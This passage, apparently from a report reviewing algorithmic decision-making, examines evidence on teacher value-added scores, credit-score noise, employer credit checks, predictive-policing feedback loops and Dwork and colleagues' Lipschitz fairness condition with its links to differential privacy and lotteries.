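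Inflated earlier scores would have made Wysocki look worse however large her class was. Education Week (2012), summarising a Washington Post report, noted that more than half her pupils had come from another elementary school. Suppose cheating had raised the earlier scores of half the class by 10 points each, and each extra point raised a pupil's expected result by 0.8. The class's expected average would be 4 points too high, and that error alone would put an average teacher most of the way to dismissal. Jason Kamras, a district official, told the Post that the evidence of cheating was "suggestive" but not conclusive, and that the district had treated Wysocki fairly. O'Neil points out that Kamras demanded much firmer evidence against the score than the district had needed to act on it.

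O'Neil's account of the dismissals is less careful. She writes that Mathematica's scoring system tagged Wysocki and 205 other teachers as failures, but most of the district's teachers had no individual value-added score. According to The Hechinger Report, only 26 of the 165 teachers dismissed in an early round had one. Two years after Wysocki's dismissal, the district used the model for 440 of its roughly 4,000 teachers. Classroom observations and other measures therefore probably accounted for most of the 206 dismissals.

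*D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that Mathematica had also miscalculated 44 of those 440 ratings, half too low and half too high. The district had fired one teacher as a result and was trying to reinstate that teacher.

### Evidence that value-added works

The case for value-added scores is stronger than Wysocki's story suggests. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, linked school and tax records for more than a million children. They found that the scores predicted teachers' effects on test results with little bias if the model accounted for pupils' earlier test scores. Pupils whose teachers had high scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value,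 or roughly $9,000 a pupil in a class of 28.

These findings are compatible with O'Neil's complaint about noise, because a measure can be right on average across thousands of teachers and badly wrong about one of them. The findings are hard to apply to Washington, because nobody's job depended on the scores for most of the years the study covered. Chetty and his colleagues warned that high stakes could lead teachers to cheat or teach to the test, which is what Wysocki thought had happened at Barnard.

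In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers whose IMPACT ratings fell just below the line for a dismissal warning with teachers just above it, who should have been almost identical. The warning made teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread between teachers). But Dee and Wyckoff measured that improvement by IMPACT scores, so some teachers may only have learned what the evaluators wanted.

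*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of this problem by measuring pupils' achievement. When teachers with low ratings left, the next pupils did better under the replacements, by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. These are large gains for a school policy. If IMPACT had mostly been dismissing good teachers by mistake, achievement should have fallen.

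Other places did not repeat Washington's success. Most American states reformed their teacher evaluations at around the same time, partly in response to federal incentives. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Joshua Bleiberg, Eric Brunner and colleagues, 2021) used the states' different starting dates to estimate the effect on pupils across the country. It found no effect on average, with enough precision to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations. One likely reason is that Washington dismissed teachers and paid large bonuses based on its ratings, while many other districts did little with theirs. IMPACT may well have helped Washington's pupils, even if it wronged Wysocki, but the national results give other districts little reason to expect the same gains.

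### Noise and gaps in credit scores

Small samples also affect lending. A borrower who has had one credit card for a year has what lenders call a thin file, and a score based on it is a guess from very few events.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports for 50 million Americans to measure how much less accurate credit scores are for minority and low-income applicants. To include rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They then took pairs of applicants, one who defaulted and one who didn't, and measured how often the credit score ranked them correctly. The score performed 7% worse for minority applicants than for others and 9% worse for those in the lowest quarter of incomes. If it ranked 90% of pairs correctly for other applicants, it would rank about 84% correctly for minority applicants.

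Blattner and Nelson found that changing the formula hardly changed the difference in accuracy between groups. They gave minority borrowers more weight, used modern machine learning with 219 details from each credit report, and trained separate models for each group, even though lenders may not build separate models for each race. Thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of accounts explained about half of the difference. Similarly, Prosperity Now's *Credit Models Rank Risk Similarly but Differ in How Risk Is Segmented*, which covers 44.7 million mortgages, found that the leading scores put borrowers in much the same order.

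A lender can reason correctly and still refuse a good borrower because her credit file is thin. Suppose applicants have an average default risk of 12%, the bank lends below 10%, and one applicant's record points to a risk of 6%. If her file is thick, the bank might give her record 80% of the weight and the average 20%, which puts her risk at 7.2%, so she gets the loan. If her file is thin and her record deserves only 30% of the weight, the estimate is 10.2% and the bank refuses her. Statisticians shrink teachers' scores toward the average in the same way. This shrinkage also weakens O'Neil's contrast between e-scores and proper credit scores, because the less a lender knows about an applicant's own behaviour, the more it has to rely on how people like her behaved.

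Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals between minority and other applicants by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minorities would go to people who had been mistakenly refused even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures come from a model of the mortgage market that holds everything else constant, so they are a better guide to the size of the problem than to the effect of any particular reform.

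More precise scores would still leave large differences between groups. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. On a scale from 300 to 850, the average score was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. It was 740 for people whose parents' income was in the top fifth and 630 for people whose parents' income was in the bottom fifth. Black people from families at the 90th percentile of income had scores similar to those of White people from families at the 25th.

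Late payment was the main cause of these gaps. In the four years before turning 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment, compared with 36% of White Americans. The most common late payments were on phone, electricity, gas and similar bills that had gone to debt collectors. Missing files do not explain the gaps, since by age 30 Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts on their reports and White Americans had 11.

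The score did not exaggerate the differences in later repayment either. Among people in their late thirties and early forties with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years. The figures were 54% for borrowers from the poorest fifth of families and 43% for those from the richest fifth. Simulations by Blattner and Nelson suggest how a score can be noisier for a group and still appear generous to it. When groups differ in their underlying risk, noise can produce this pattern without any bias in the formula.

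More accurate scores may not always reduce inequality. In the health care case, using a better target led to more Black patients being selected. In credit, however, Bakker and colleagues calculate that adding the information carried by race would widen the gap between Black and White scores from about 100 points to about 130. The legal ban on using race makes the scores slightly less accurate but more equal.

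The study also suggests that a payment record reflects more than a person's own conduct. Income and wealth explained at most 35% of the differences in late payment between groups. Among White people from families at the 25th percentile of income, 64% of those who grew up in Indianapolis had fallen seriously behind, compared with 33% of those who grew up in Brooklyn. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers attributed at least half of the differences between hometowns to childhood exposure to those places. Even if a credit score excludes an applicant's address, the payment record it uses still partly reflects where she grew up.

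Proxies can also mislead people who check scores for bias. In 2022 VantageScore, the company behind the score in the study, reported that the score showed no racial bias. Its analysis used the racial make-up of postcodes in place of each borrower's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result with the same method, but when they used the race that people had reported to the census, they found the racial differences in repayment at a given score.

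## How a score can help cause what it predicts

Suppose Maria, the borrower with one late payment, accepts the kind of offer that lenders make to people with poor e-scores. She borrows $10,000 over three years at 25% interest instead of 10%, so she pays about $398 a month instead of $323. If the extra $75 makes her default, the lender records one more default among people with her score, and the score looks slightly more accurate.

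This is a feedback loop, a process in which a score changes people's lives or the recorded data in a way that makes the score look right. Maria's case is the first kind, because she really did default. A loop can also change only the records. If police search one street more often than another, they will find more drugs there, even if people on both streets use drugs equally. Better records would correct the false difference between the streets, but they would still show that Maria defaulted.

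### From bad credit to joblessness and back

In O'Neil's main example of a life-changing feedback loop, an employer checks an applicant's credit report and rejects her over unpaid bills. Without a wage, she falls further behind, her report gets worse, and the next employer has more reason to reject her. People with savings can keep paying their bills while they look for work, so the loop mostly affects poor people.

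Corbae and Glover, in *Employer Credit Checks*, built an economic model of this trap. In their model, people who repay their debts also tend to be better workers, so employers have good reason to check applicants' credit. An unemployed worker with poor credit then struggles to find a job and cannot repair her credit without one. The trap therefore doesn't require employers to be prejudiced or mistaken.

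It is hard to measure whether bad credit itself keeps people out of work, because an illness or a divorce can damage both a person's credit and their career. To address this, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used a difference in how long bankruptcy flags stay on American credit reports. Credit agencies delete the flag for a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which people repay part of their debts, after seven years. They delete the flag for a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which people give up assets instead, after ten. The researchers compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 flags disappeared, using credit records for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

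Losing the flag immediately raised people's credit scores by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, their credit card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of nearly half. But employment rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 0.4 points. The effect on employment was also small for minorities and in the years just after the financial crisis.

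Dobbie and colleagues then checked what an old bankruptcy predicts. People whose bankruptcy flags had recently disappeared were much more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than people with similar credit scores who had never gone bankrupt, but the two groups were about equally likely to be in the same job three years later. Lenders therefore have reason to consider an old bankruptcy, while employers have little.

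This is a fairly weak test of O'Neil's loop, because the flag was seven years old and most of these people still had other bad marks on their reports. Employers also care more about recent trouble. In one survey, 31% to 61% of employers, depending on the job, ranked debts in collection as the most important item on a credit report, compared with 3% to 17% for bankruptcies. In Sweden, deleting records of default raised employment among pawnshop borrowers by about 3 percentage points. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a default looks far worse to employers in Sweden because missed payments are much rarer there.

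### What happened when states banned the checks

Eleven American states have restricted employers' use of credit reports, most with exceptions for some jobs, such as those in finance. These bans are a better test because they keep employers from seeing recent missed payments as well as old bankruptcies.

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, used a survey that followed American households from 2008 to 2013. They studied unemployed people who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses, and compared how their job-finding rate changed in states that introduced bans and in states that didn't. The bans increased that rate by 28%, which would mean finding work about seven weeks earlier. The gain appeared only among people whose previous jobs were of a kind the bans covered, so a general improvement in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

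*No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, found a similar benefit by comparing neighbourhoods. Employment rose by roughly 3.7% to 7.5% after a ban where the average credit score was below 620, but fell in relative terms where the average was between 630 and 650. The researchers also examined 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers in low-score areas, having lost one way of screening people, began asking more often for degrees and experience.

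This substitution may have hurt Black workers. Ballance and colleagues found that the bans raised unemployment among Black people of prime working age by 1 percentage point relative to white people. Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimate in *Deleting a Signal* that bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points and increased involuntary job losses among Black new hires by 4 points. They attribute this mainly to other screening tools, such as interviews, whose errors are about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white applicants.

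A capable Black applicant with a clean credit report may meet an interviewer who misjudges him. Before the ban on credit checks, the report could partly make up for the interview, but afterwards the employer has only the interview to go on. Even if a credit report is a poor proxy for diligence, it can still be better evidence than an interviewer's impression.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measure different people. If bans help applicants with bad credit at the expense of others, total employment can stay the same, and none of these researchers found much change in it. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that their 28% increase would raise the employed share of financially distressed people by about 2 percentage points. These people are 18% of the labour force, so overall employment would rise by less than 0.4 points. In *Unintended Consequences of Employer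 Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortés, Glover and Tasci found that employers advertised fewer jobs in the affected occupations relative to exempt ones.

The findings on how long people kept their jobs are harder to reconcile. Friedberg and colleagues found that distressed people hired after a ban kept their jobs longer, whereas Bartik and Nelson found that Black new hires lost theirs more often. The survey Friedberg and colleagues used included too few Black job seekers in the affected states to resolve the disagreement.

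The evidence supports O'Neil's claim that credit checks keep some struggling people out of work, but gives less support to her claim of a spiral. In states that later banned these checks, 21.5% of distressed job seekers found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job seekers. Suppose credit checks caused that whole gap, and that staying unemployed makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to miss a payment. Then for every 100 distressed job seekers, the checks would keep about 6 out of work and cause about 2 extra missed payments. That would be serious for those two people, but most of the others would have missed payments or found no work even without a credit check.

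### How patrols shape the crime records

O'Neil worries about software used to decide where police patrol. Police usually learn about burglaries from victims but mostly discover vagrancy and drug use themselves. If a department enters those minor offences into its software, each patrol in a poor neighbourhood can produce new records that justify the next patrol.

PredPol, one of the best-known companies in this business, modeled crimes like earthquakes, which tend to have aftershocks nearby. The predicted rate at a location is a baseline plus θωe^(−ωt) for each past incident, where t is the number of days since the incident. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary today raises the predicted rate by 0.02 crimes a day, and the increase halves in about a week. Although the model has no data on race or income, it counts only the crimes that someone recorded.

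Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the problem with a simpler model. An urn holds one red ball for each recorded incident in district A and one black ball for each in district B. Every day the police draw a ball and patrol the district it stands for. They then return the ball, adding another of the same colour if they discovered a crime.

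Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 incidents on record in A and 40 in B. The table compares the urn's rule with two alternatives, using averages where the results depend on chance.

| Where police patrol | Records after 100 more incidents (A to B) | Records after 1,000 more incidents (A to B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the district with more records | 160 to 40 (80% in A) | 1,060 to 40 (96% in A) |
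| In proportion to the records, as in the urn | 120 to 80 (60% in A) | 660 to 440 (60% in A) |
| Whichever district a coin toss picks | 110 to 90 (55% in A) | 560 to 540 (51% in A) |

Proportional patrols never correct the original error. Police spend 60% of their time in A, so on average 60% of the new crimes they discover are there, which seems to confirm the old figure. In any one city, A's share of the records also drifts by chance before settling. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution. For these starting numbers, its mean is 60% and it usually falls between 50% and 70%. If the police had started with only 6 records in A and 4 elsewhere, it could easily end up between 30% and 86%. The coin toss does correct the error, because the records no longer influence where police look.

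If crime rates differ even slightly, the urn's rule eventually sends every patrol to one district. When a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the records grow like savings at two different interest rates, and B's share approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, B's share reaches 60% only after about 7,000 incidents and 90% after more than a trillion. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two Oakland neighbourhoods, using estimates of drug crime and gradually removing old records. The neighbourhood with more estimated drug crime should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with practically all of them.

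Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police regardless of where patrols are sent. If reports reflect true crime and make up half of the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, slightly more than the correct share of 52.4%. But when the researchers simulated PredPol's own model, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. In practice, reporting rates also vary between neighbourhoods.

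They also propose correcting the data by randomly discarding some discovered incidents, with a larger share discarded in places police visit more. If A received 60% of patrols and B received 40%, the department would keep 40% of the incidents it discovers in A and 60% of those in B. If the two districts had equal crime, they would then add equal numbers of records.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They chose drug crimes because a national health survey gave them an independent estimate of how many people used drugs. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of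 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

That result only reproduced a bias already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predictions then became increasingly concentrated on the places the algorithm had already picked. Since the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but doesn't measure how much they find in practice.

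PredPol objected that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol also conceded that the loop is a danger with the wrong data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that reports of other crimes may be biased too, since communities differ in how much they report.

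The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the trial for racial bias in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly assigned to come from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

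The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime was also reported there. Arrests per 100 reported crimes were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 in the third.

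Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, although random assignment makes it harder to bias the result. The choice of comparison matters more, because if the analysts were already sending police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would pass the test. The Markup (2021) made much the same point about the founders' research.

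The trial was also poorly suited to detect a loop that builds up over months. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so each could use records that the other's patrols produced. Because the algorithm used reported crimes, the extra arrests in its boxes did not feed directly into later predictions. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism might be warranted if a system used arrests or offences that police pursue at their discretion. The trial and the Oakland simulation are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the choice of data matters more than the algorithm.

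### From places to drivers

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, another early Californian user, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

Other agencies now make predictions about individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI searches records from licence plate readers and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. According to a 404 Media investigation quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

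Stops like these can distort records just as patrols do. Officers who search only flagged cars will find drugs only in flagged cars. An agency may treat those finds as proof that its system works, even though it has learned nothing about the drivers who weren't flagged.

### Learning from the people a score rejects

The same gap appears wherever an institution sees results only for the people it accepts. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers see how well someone performs only after hiring them, and courts see reoffending only among prisoners they release.

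When the bank knew only Maria's postcode, it refused her a loan because it put the risk of default there at 13%, above its 10% cut-off. The bank makes no loans in that postcode, so even if the true risk has since fallen to 7%, nobody there can show it by repaying one, and the estimate stays at 13%. If the bank had instead estimated 7% when the true risk was 13%, it would have lent money, suffered losses and corrected its estimate. Its overestimates of risk therefore last longer than its underestimates. Accuracy statistics that cover only people who received loans won't reveal these overestimates either.

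The bank could find out by accepting a few of these applicants at random. Suppose it refuses 10,000 of them a year and lends to 400 others chosen by lottery. It should see about 52 defaults if its estimate is right and about 28 if the true risk is 7%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a repaid loan and $9,000 lost on a default, the 400 loans would lose about $120,000 if the estimate is right and earn about $120,000 if the true risk is 7%. In the second case, the bank would learn that its refusals had been losing it about $3 million a year in profit.

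But random acceptance would not expose the loop in Maria's expensive loan. If everyone with her score pays 25% interest, the lender can't tell whether they default because they were bad risks or because the payments were too high. To find out, it would have to offer a randomly chosen group of them 10% interest and see whether they defaulted less.

Mistakes in these experiments can hurt people. A borrower who defaults on a test loan ends up with a worse credit record, and a court could hardly release dangerous prisoners by lottery. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen districts is much easier to defend. A decision rule that gives each person a probability of each outcome, as in Dwork and colleagues' paper, would produce some of this evidence in normal use, as long as everyone had some chance of acceptance.

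## The fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues

Fairness through blindness fails when the remaining data still reveal the attribute a bank has deleted, as Maria's postcode might reveal her race. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They point to an informal 2009 study, nicknamed "Gaydar", in which Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting the man's own answer from his profile would hide very little. When a company holds months or years of someone's browsing history, perhaps nobody knows which details reveal the person's group, so the company cannot delete them one by one.

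Ignoring group membership can also discard information that a good decision needs. Suppose that in a minority group the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the most talented go into finance. An employer that ignores group membership and looks for talent among finance graduates will find the majority's best students and the minority's weaker ones. It may hire from both groups at equal rates and not notice the problem. The employer has to know which group each graduate belongs to in order to see that a minority engineering graduate is the counterpart of a majority finance graduate.

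### The "Catalog of Evils"

An appendix with this title describes six ways of treating a protected group S badly:

1. An institution checks whether people belong to S and gives members a worse outcome.
2. It checks something else that in practice picks out the same people.
3. It refuses or limits financial services in certain neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of colour. This is redlining.
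4. It stops doing business with a segment of the population in which S is over-represented, even if most people in that segment are not in S.
5. It deliberately picks the wrong members of S, so that their poor results will justify turning S away later. A careless institution can do the same damage by picking members of S at random.
6. It rejects an obviously well-qualified person from outside S, so that it can point to that case when a member of S complains of discrimination. Dwork and colleagues call this reverse tokenism.

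The fifth practice is a feedback loop like those O'Neil describes, except that someone may create it on purpose.

A law can forbid the first practice fairly easily, but it could hardly list every detail that might stand in for group membership. Dwork and colleagues therefore restrict the decisions, requiring an institution to give similar people similar chances whatever data it uses and whatever its motives.

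### Similar people, similar chances

Write M for the decision rule and Mx for the set of probabilities it gives person x. The similarity metric d gives each pair of people a distance d(x, y), which is 0 if the two should count as alike for the task at hand. The Lipschitz condition is that for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how much two people's chances differ.

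Dwork and colleagues consider two measures for D. The first, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's probabilities for each outcome. When the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, this is the difference in their chances of a loan, so chances of 52% and 48% are 0.04 apart. If a website shows each visitor one of three credit cards, one visitor might have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of seeing each card, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. Their probabilities are 0.1 apart.

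The other measure, relative ℓ∞, uses ratios. For each outcome, the larger of the two probabilities is divided by the smaller, and the measure is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. Chances of 52% and 48% have a ratio of about 1.08, which gives a difference of 0.08. The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. If an insurer gives one customer a 1% chance of a fraud investigation and another a 0.1% chance, they are only 0.009 apart by total variation. But the ratio is 10, which puts them 2.3 apart under relative ℓ∞, so the insurer would break the condition under that measure if the metric put the customers at a distance of 1.

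The ratio measure is always at least as strict as the other measure. The ratio between some chance and no chance is infinite, so a bank that used this measure could not refuse one applicant outright while giving another any chance, however different they were. Its advantage is that distances can go above 1, so a metric can separate people who are rather different from people who are extremely different.

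With either measure, a rule that treats people differently will usually have to use chance. A hard cut-off accepts every applicant on one side and rejects every applicant on the other, so the total variation distance between their outcome probabilities is 1. This breaks the condition if the metric puts two applicants on opposite sides only 0.04 apart. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because there will be similar people on either side of the new one too.

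Suppose a regulator sets the distance between two applicants at 0.2 for each percentage point of difference in their default risk, up to a maximum of 1, and a bank has applicants at every tenth of a point. Neighbours on this scale are 0.02 apart. Unless the bank decides partly at random, it has to give all neighbours the same answer, which means accepting or refusing everybody. If it does use randomness, it can lower the probability of a loan in a straight line, from 100% at a risk of 7.5% to zero at 12.5%. Applicants with risks of 9.9% and 10.1% then have chances of 52% and 48%. Maria, whose payment record put her risk at 8%, has a 90% chance of the loan that the old cut-off would have given her for certain.

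This metric depends only on default risk, so it also rules out indirect redlining. Two applicants with the same risk are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their postcodes. Reverse tokenism becomes harder, since a bank that wants to reject one excellent applicant has to reduce the chances of all the others like her. A bank that picks weak members of S to build up a bad record for the group must also give strong members of S similar chances to strong applicants from outside S, because their risks are similar.

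This protection depends entirely on the distances. If the regulator had estimated default risk from postcodes, redlining could satisfy the condition. The condition also sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so a bank satisfies it by refusing everybody or by giving everybody a 30% chance of a loan.

### Three applicants and a lender

Dwork and colleagues call a party like Capital One, which states its losses, the vendor, and a party like the tracking firm, which computes the rule, the data owner. The metric comes from outside, and they expect a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. It is public and open to revision. Under the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can target people with good credit and another can target people with poor credit.

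Dwork and colleagues promise the vendor that the fairness guarantee will free it from regulatory worries. That would be true only if regulators and courts accepted the condition as proof of fair treatment.

The data owner's task is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum of unknowns within limits that are also weighted sums of those unknowns. Computers solve such problems efficiently. The unknowns here are people's probabilities, and every pair of people adds a limit. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but a million form about 500 billion. The solution also covers only the people in the program, so the data owner must still work out how to extend it to new applicants.

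A lender has three applicants, A, B and C, with distances of 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. The lender wants only A as a customer. It loses 1 if it refuses A, and c for each of B and C that it approves. Without the fairness condition, it would approve only A and lose nothing. The table shows its best rule under the condition, using total variation, for two values of c.

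| | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Expected number of loans | Lender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Condition, c = 0.4 | 100% | 90% | 60% | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Condition, c = 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0.7 | 0.78 |

These numbers can be derived by starting with everyone's chance at zero and raising A's. Each percentage point saves the lender 0.01. For the first 10 points, B and C can stay at zero. After that, B's chance has to rise along with A's, so each further point costs 0.01c. Once A reaches 40%, C's chance has to rise too, and the cost doubles to 0.02c. When c is 0.4, the cost is 0.008 a point, still less than the saving, so the lender continues until A reaches 100%. When c is 0.6, the cost is 0.012 a point, so the lender stops at 40%.

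The lender makes more loans in the first case than in the second, even though the metric is the same. In the second case, A would certainly have got a loan without the condition, but with it she will probably not get one. B gains a 30% chance, C gains nothing, and the lender makes fewer loans than it would without the condition. If c were above 1, the lender would stop even earlier, giving A a 10% chance and the others none, so the condition would hurt A without helping anyone.

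This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes the condition will help the poor. The condition requires a lender to treat B much like A, and the lender can comply by treating A worse rather than B better. Which option the lender chooses depends on how expensive B and C are to serve, and O'Neil is mainly concerned with people whom companies consider expensive to serve.

The switch at c = 0.5 is also sudden. A rise in the lender's costs from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts A's chance from 100% to 40% and C's from 60% to zero. The Lipschitz condition allows the lender to change its treatment of the same person this abruptly because it limits only how differently the lender treats two people at the same time.

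The condition still holds after further processing. If a tracking firm assigns visitors to categories in a way that satisfies the condition, and Capital One chooses each visitor's card from the category alone, the choice of cards will also satisfy it, whatever formula Capital One uses. This is no longer guaranteed if Capital One also uses its own information about the visitor.

### The link to differential privacy

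Differential privacy, from Dwork's earlier work, has the same mathematical form as the fairness condition. A curator holds a database and adds randomness to the answers it gives an analyst. The answers are ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. This is the Lipschitz condition with databases in place of people, the ratio measure as D, and a distance between two databases of ε times the number of people who are in only one of them.

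The same arithmetic applies to loan applicants. If two of them are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other must have at least about a 56% chance. The randomness blurs small differences between applicants and makes the lender's selection slightly less accurate, much as the randomness used for privacy hides whether a person is in the data and makes the analyst's answers slightly less accurate.

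This similarity lets Dwork and colleagues borrow the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar devised for private data analysis in 2007. It avoids solving a very large linear program. For each person x, the data owner picks a person y at random, with nearby people much more likely to be picked than distant ones, and treats x as it would treat y. The loss in this version of the problem is the distance between x and y, so it measures how badly the treatment fits the person rather than how much money the lender loses.

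In the paper, the weight on each y is e^(−d(x, y)), which is slightly too steep to meet the fairness condition. The weights must be scaled to add up to 1, and because the scaling also varies from person to person, two people's chances can differ by up to twice their distance. For the three applicants above, A's and B's chances of being treated as A differ by 0.127 on the ratio measure, although A and B are only 0.1 apart. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives the general guarantee with this factor of two. Halving the distances in the exponent fixes the problem and changes only the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorems.

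After that correction, the data owner treats A as herself 36% of the time, as B 34% and as C 30%. The distances are so small that who A is has almost no effect on the mechanism's choice. If the distances were ten times larger, the figures would be 57%, 35% and 8%.

How well the mechanism works in a large population depends on how many ways people can differ, which mathematicians measure by the doubling dimension of the metric. This is the smallest k such that, for any person and any distance R, 2^k balls of radius R/2 can cover everyone within R of that person. If people differ only in a credit score, the balls are intervals, and two half-length intervals cover the original one, so k is 1. On a flat map, the balls are circles, and it takes seven half-size circles to cover the original one, so k is about 2.8. Each further independent way people differ raises k.

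Dwork and colleagues prove that if k is bounded and no two people are too close together, the exponential mechanism's average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are. The constant in their proof grows at least exponentially with k, so the bound is weak for a metric with dozens of dimensions. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable. For every k of at least 2, they construct a population with a doubling dimension of at most a fixed multiple of k, in which any rule that satisfies the ratio version of the condition has an average loss at least proportional to k.

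Together, the theorems imply that meeting the condition can lead to a greater loss as the metric includes more features of people. A metric based on one credit score is crude but keeps the loss small. Including illness, divorce and local job losses may describe people better, but may also make decisions less precise. The theorems give little idea of how large the loss would be in practice. In the proof of the second theorem, the unavoidable loss is one hundredth of k in a population spread over a sphere of radius 100k, so each person's treatment might be only slightly off. The paper leaves open how much of the gap between its two results future work could close.

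### Lotteries near a cut-off

Research funders already do something similar to drawing lots for loans or jobs. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have drawn lots to choose between proposals above a minimum standard. Funders often hope that lotteries will spare their panels long arguments about tiny differences in quality.

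Near a cut-off, a lottery costs the institution little because it expects to gain or lose little on each applicant. Maria's bank expects to gain $10 from an applicant with a 9.9% risk and to lose $10 on one with a 10.1% risk. If applicants' risks are spread evenly between 7.5% and 12.5%, the straight-line rule costs the bank about $21 per applicant in that range compared with a hard cut-off, and nothing on anyone outside it.

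Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires such lotteries. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a good, meaning that others owe them in particular a duty of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. A hospital that simply gives it to the first patient acts as if the second had no claim. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims, so that the second patient also has a chance of getting the kidney. Jain and colleagues add that the hospital has only estimated those survival rates, so the difference may not be real.

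Broome's principle is more demanding than Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition. It requires that people with stronger claims get a better chance and that everyone with a claim get some chance, whereas a hospital could satisfy the Lipschitz condition by giving everyone the same chance or by refusing everyone.

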